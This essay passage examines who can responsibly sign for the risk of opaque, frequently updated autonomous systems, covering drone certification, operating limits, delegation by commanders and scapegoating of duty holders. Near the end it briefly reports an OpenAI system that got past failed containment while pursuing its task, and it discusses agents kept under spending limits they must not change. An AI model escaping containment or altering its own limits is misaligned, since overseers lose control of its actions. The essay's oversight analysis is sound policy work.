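Many AI systems are opaque, meaning that their users, and perhaps even their developers, can't see how they get from inputs to outputs. This makes it harder to know what a signature covers. In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues compare the problem to driving. In Britain, a certificate shows that a car is roadworthy, and a separate licence shows that its driver is competent. An autonomous machine takes over some of the driver's judgement, but the organisations that train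 people aren't equipped to check the data that trained the machine.

Spayne and colleagues propose a further certificate stating that a machine can safely operate itself. It would begin as an interim approval, become permanent only after extensive use, and could be withdrawn at any time. These are preliminary conclusions from doctoral research, and the researchers were still testing the model through interviews when they published. They also think that buying machines meant to be autonomous as a rule is not viable for now.

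A duty holder can meaningfully sign for a system's risk even when nobody can explain its reasoning. For example, they can sign for how often a drone has failed over farmland in daylight without knowing why it failed, but that evidence is little help in judging the risk over a town at night. Under York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), developers should therefore define where a system may operate and also show that it remains safe if it strays outside those conditions. But the guidance covers only work done before the system enters service, and it relies on an existing definition of "sufficiently safe". A signatory who receives all the evidence specified in the guidance must still judge whether that definition is acceptable and arrange for someone to monitor the system in use.

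Frequent updates are a harder problem than opacity. As calculated earlier, an operator needs about 30,000 crash-free hours to support a claim of one crash in 10,000 hours. A fleet of 100 drones, each flying 300 hours a month, takes a month to reach that total. If the supplier changes the software every month, each version is replaced just as the evidence for it is complete. The signature should therefore name the software version, and each new version should again fly first over empty land.

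Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that commanders should avoid opaque systems by default. In their view, a commander should not deploy one without knowing what mistakes it might make and how serious they could be. They treat judgement as a limited resource that tiredness and overload deplete, and they support using an opaque system mainly when the commander's judgement would otherwise run out.

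Their test for unnecessary delegation is less convincing. They suggest that someone who delegates tasks to an opaque system should end the day with almost no capacity for judgement left, because otherwise the delegation was premature. But nobody can measure that capacity accurately, and a commander who aims to use nearly all of it has little left if the system does something unexpected. Keeping a reserve would be safer, even if it means delegating slightly more than turns out to be necessary.

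DeBardeleben worries that a machine, unlike a human operator, has no career to lose. When an AI system acts badly, the people around it bear the consequences, so fear of consequences can't restrain the system when it acts. He doesn't measure how much of human operators' care comes from this fear, and it may be less than he supposes. His practical advice doesn't depend on how much does. He recommends narrow permissions, separate approval for sensitive actions, reliable records and a way to undo mistakes.

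A signatory can inspect and test these controls even when the model itself is opaque. If a bank limits an agent's spending to £1,000 a day, the agent can't spend more than £7,000 between weekly reviews, however badly it reasons. The signatory can accept that loss without understanding the model, as long as the agent can't change the limit or do harm another way.

### When the signatory becomes a scapegoat

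Making one person accountable can be unfair if others made the important choices. A signatory may take the blame for a fault that the supplier hid, or for a budget cut that ruled out a precaution. The Military Aviation Authority notes that only the courts can settle whether a risk was acceptable, and only after an accident or incident. A nervous duty holder might therefore refuse useful work, or collect documents for a future trial instead of reducing the risk.

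The British rules give operating duty holders some protection. Duty holders should have all the means they need to manage the risk, and can record a formal objection to a plan that would undermine safety. If budget planners overrule the objection, a named official of at least two-star rank or equivalent must take responsibility for that decision. Even then, nobody can oblige the duty holder to accept the risk.

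These protections do little if refusing would end an officer's career, or if the officer has no time to read what needs signing. A duty holder who reviews 200 risks in a four-hour meeting has 72 seconds for each. An inquiry could test whether the signatures reflect real decisions by checking how often duty holders had refused a request or sent it back for changes, and what happened to them afterwards.

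People can also shift blame onto the machine. DeBardeleben objects to saying that OpenAI's system "went rogue", because on the available evidence it was still pursuing the task it had been given. Retraining the model might make it behave better, but would not repair the containment that failed or change who had decided to rely on it.
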